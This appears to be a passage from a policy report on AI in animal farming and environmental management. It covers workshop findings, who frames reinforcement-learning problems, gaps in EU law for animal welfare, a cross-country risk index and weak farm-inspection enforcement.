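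Most people Li asked at the industry meeting said that better welfare would follow naturally from monitoring. Like the farmers' claim that healthy animals are productive animals, this is most convincing for harms that cost the farm money, such as disease. The people Li asked can also point to a shortage of workers. Ryan and Blok's study gives figures showing that the share of European farm managers under 35 fell from 7.3% in 2005 to 6.5% in 2020. If a farm can't find a worker, a camera that watches all night may be better than leaving the animals unwatched.

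Ryan and Blok explored these arguments in a half-day workshop with 14 experts. Participants chose a side of the room to show their view, and stood near the front if they were confident or near the back if they were not. The group split evenly on whether AI would help or harm animals overall, and everyone stood at the back except one person who strongly expected harm. Ten participants expected AI to benefit farmers overall, and the four who disagreed stood at the back.

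The resulting scenario is a fictional report written from 2032. In it, a 2029 law requires slaughterhouses to monitor animals' distress, but farms have no similar duty, and those with the worst records avoid monitoring. Some companies give farms robots free of charge in return for their data. Two of the three workshop groups thought mandatory AI checks were unlikely but would have a large effect.

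The study ends with five recommendations to governments: education about AI, ethical guidelines, realistic science policy, protection of the public from harm, and clearer rules on sharing data. None limits stocking density or the number of animals, though Ryan and Blok add that governments shouldn't neglect basics such as a good barn with enough space.

### Who defines the problem

In public policy, the people who write a controller's problem may have more influence than the officials who approve its answers. Chapman and colleagues describe three kinds of power over a reinforcement-learning system:

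- *Decision-making power* is the ability to choose a reward that favours one group's interests.
- *Agenda-setting power* is the ability to decide which rewards and simulated environments are possible in the first place.
- *World-making power* is the ability to shape what everyone takes for granted, such as what the program observes and which actions exist.

In a fishery, a designer can let the program observe one fish stock or the whole ecosystem around it. The program can set a yearly quota or close particular areas at particular times. Officials may still make the final decision, but they choose from options that someone else has defined.

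Chapman and colleagues worry most about private companies in this role. Their second example is a program that chooses among a carbon tax, subsidies for renewable energy and the protection of nature to keep a simulated planet within environmental limits. Unlike a climate forecast, this program requires a list of permitted policies, and a company that supplies the program has a financial interest in what goes on the list.

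They accept that people with power have always framed environmental problems to suit themselves. In their view, RL adds opacity, because it is hard to find out why a neural network chose an action. That is a serious difficulty in complex systems, but less so in simple ones. A policy that turns one stock estimate into one quota can be drawn as a curve that fishing crews can argue about.

If a fish stock collapses under a learned policy, responsibility could fall on the developer, the agency that adopted the policy, the scientists who estimated the stock or the crews who misreported their catch. The developer could argue that nobody could have foreseen the result because the policy came from the program's interaction with its environment. Blame was hard to assign even without software in the northern cod fishery, where both the scientists who assessed the stock and the government made mistakes.

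Chapman and colleagues recommend consulting the communities that depend on the resource, using open software with documented training, and deciding in advance who is legally responsible. An agency could do much of this by publishing the states, actions and reward before training starts, and by naming the official who can suspend the policy. When they wrote in 2022, reinforcement learning for environmental policy was still mostly a proposal, so there was time to take these steps.

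### What European law protects

The EU's AI Act applies to systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. It doesn't cover barn computers that follow rules written entirely by people, which make up most of the automated control now in use on farms. It does cover learned controllers, but its strictest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. As adopted in 2024, the Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit and policing but not the care of animals. AI can also count as high-risk when it is a safety component of a regulated product. The Act defines such a component as one whose failure endangers "persons or property", so harm to a farm animal seems to count only as harm to property.

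The Act gives the environment more protection. Article 1 lists environmental protection among the Act's aims, and providers of high-risk systems must report serious harm to the environment as a serious incident.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and a voluntary code explains how developers can comply with them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code lists "non-human welfare" and the environment among example risks that developers draw on when they identify what could go wrong. Neither is among the four risks that the chapter says developers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

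The code also has a narrow scope. Its drafters expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 developers of the most advanced models. It covers models but not the systems other companies build with them, and it covers only risks that come from unusually advanced capabilities and significantly affect the EU market. A developer could reasonably use the code to justify testing how its model treats animals, as HarvestBench does, but a company that uses the model to run a barn has no duties under the code.

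Machinery law mentions animals more directly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which applies from January 2027, aims to protect people's health and safety and, "where appropriate", domestic animals and property, as well as the environment "where applicable". The recitals, as reproduced in EU Monitor's *Regulation 2023/1230* (2023), refer to risks from a machine's intended use and from misuse that its maker could reasonably foresee. This wording fits dangers such as a manure robot that knocks cows over, but it fits poorly when a machine works exactly as intended, such as a fan controller that saves fuel by keeping the air barely acceptable. Fawns are not domestic animals, so a harvester that kills them would be covered only if this counts as a danger to the environment.

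| EU text | Animals | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, as adopted in 2024 | No specific protection; harm may count as damage to property | Among the Act's aims; serious harm is a reportable incident |
| Code for general-purpose models | "Non-human welfare" is an example risk | An example risk |
| Machinery regulation | Domestic animals, "where appropriate" | "Where applicable" |

Animal welfare law is stronger than any of these. The broiler directive limits crowding and ammonia whether a person or a program controls the fans, and German law bans shock collars on ordinary farms however good the collars' software is.

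### Comparing countries

Outside Europe, welfare law is often weaker. Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch note that the United States has no federal limit on stocking density. Hung (2026), in *Animal Welfare and Policy Risk Index (AWPRI)*, tried to compare 24 countries between 2010 and 2022. The index is the average of three scores, each between 0 and 1:

- *animal use*, such as the number of animals slaughtered per person and the share of protein that comes from animals
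- *weak governance*, based on welfare laws, the rule of law and civil liberties
- *AI amplification*, based on how much a country's researchers publish on AI and precision agriculture, and how little on animal welfare

| Country, 2022 | Animal use | Weak governance | AI amplification | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China (highest) | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| United States | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
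| United Kingdom | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Kenya | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Sweden (lowest) | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

Hung stresses that the index doesn't measure how animals fare. Kenya has the second-lowest score because it uses few animals per person, although its governance score is in the weaker half. The AI score counts research papers, not machines on farms, and Hung assumes rather than shows that such research leads to harm. The AI score also depends heavily on whether Hung includes research on animal welfare, since leaving it out moves the United States ten places in the ranking.

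The index doesn't correlate significantly with the grades the charity World Animal Protection gave the same countries' laws in 2020 (rank correlation −0.26, p = 0.21). Hung concludes that the two measure different things. That is plausible, but it leaves the index without outside confirmation. An earlier version sorted countries into four tiers of risk and found AI to be the largest contributor. Hung has since rebuilt the index and withdrawn both findings, and warns governments not to base inspections or trade rules on the scores. The trend in research is clearer. Between 2010 and 2022, the median share of papers on AI rose more than sevenfold and that on precision agriculture more than sixfold, while the share on animal welfare slightly more than doubled.

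The largest gap in the index is enforcement, because few countries publish comparable figures on farm inspections. Hung cites the Animal Law Foundation's figures for England, where inspectors visited fewer than 2.5% of farms in 2024. They found breaches on 19% of those farms, and fewer than 1% of breaches led to prosecution. If breaking a rule saves a farm £1,000 a year, and the farm faces a 2.5% chance of inspection and then a 1% chance of prosecution, the fine would have to exceed £4 million to make the breach unprofitable on average. This calculation understates the real deterrent if inspectors concentrate on suspect farms or can order changes without going to court. But a supermarket that can drop a supplier after one bad audit may have more influence than the law does on how that farm sets its controllers.
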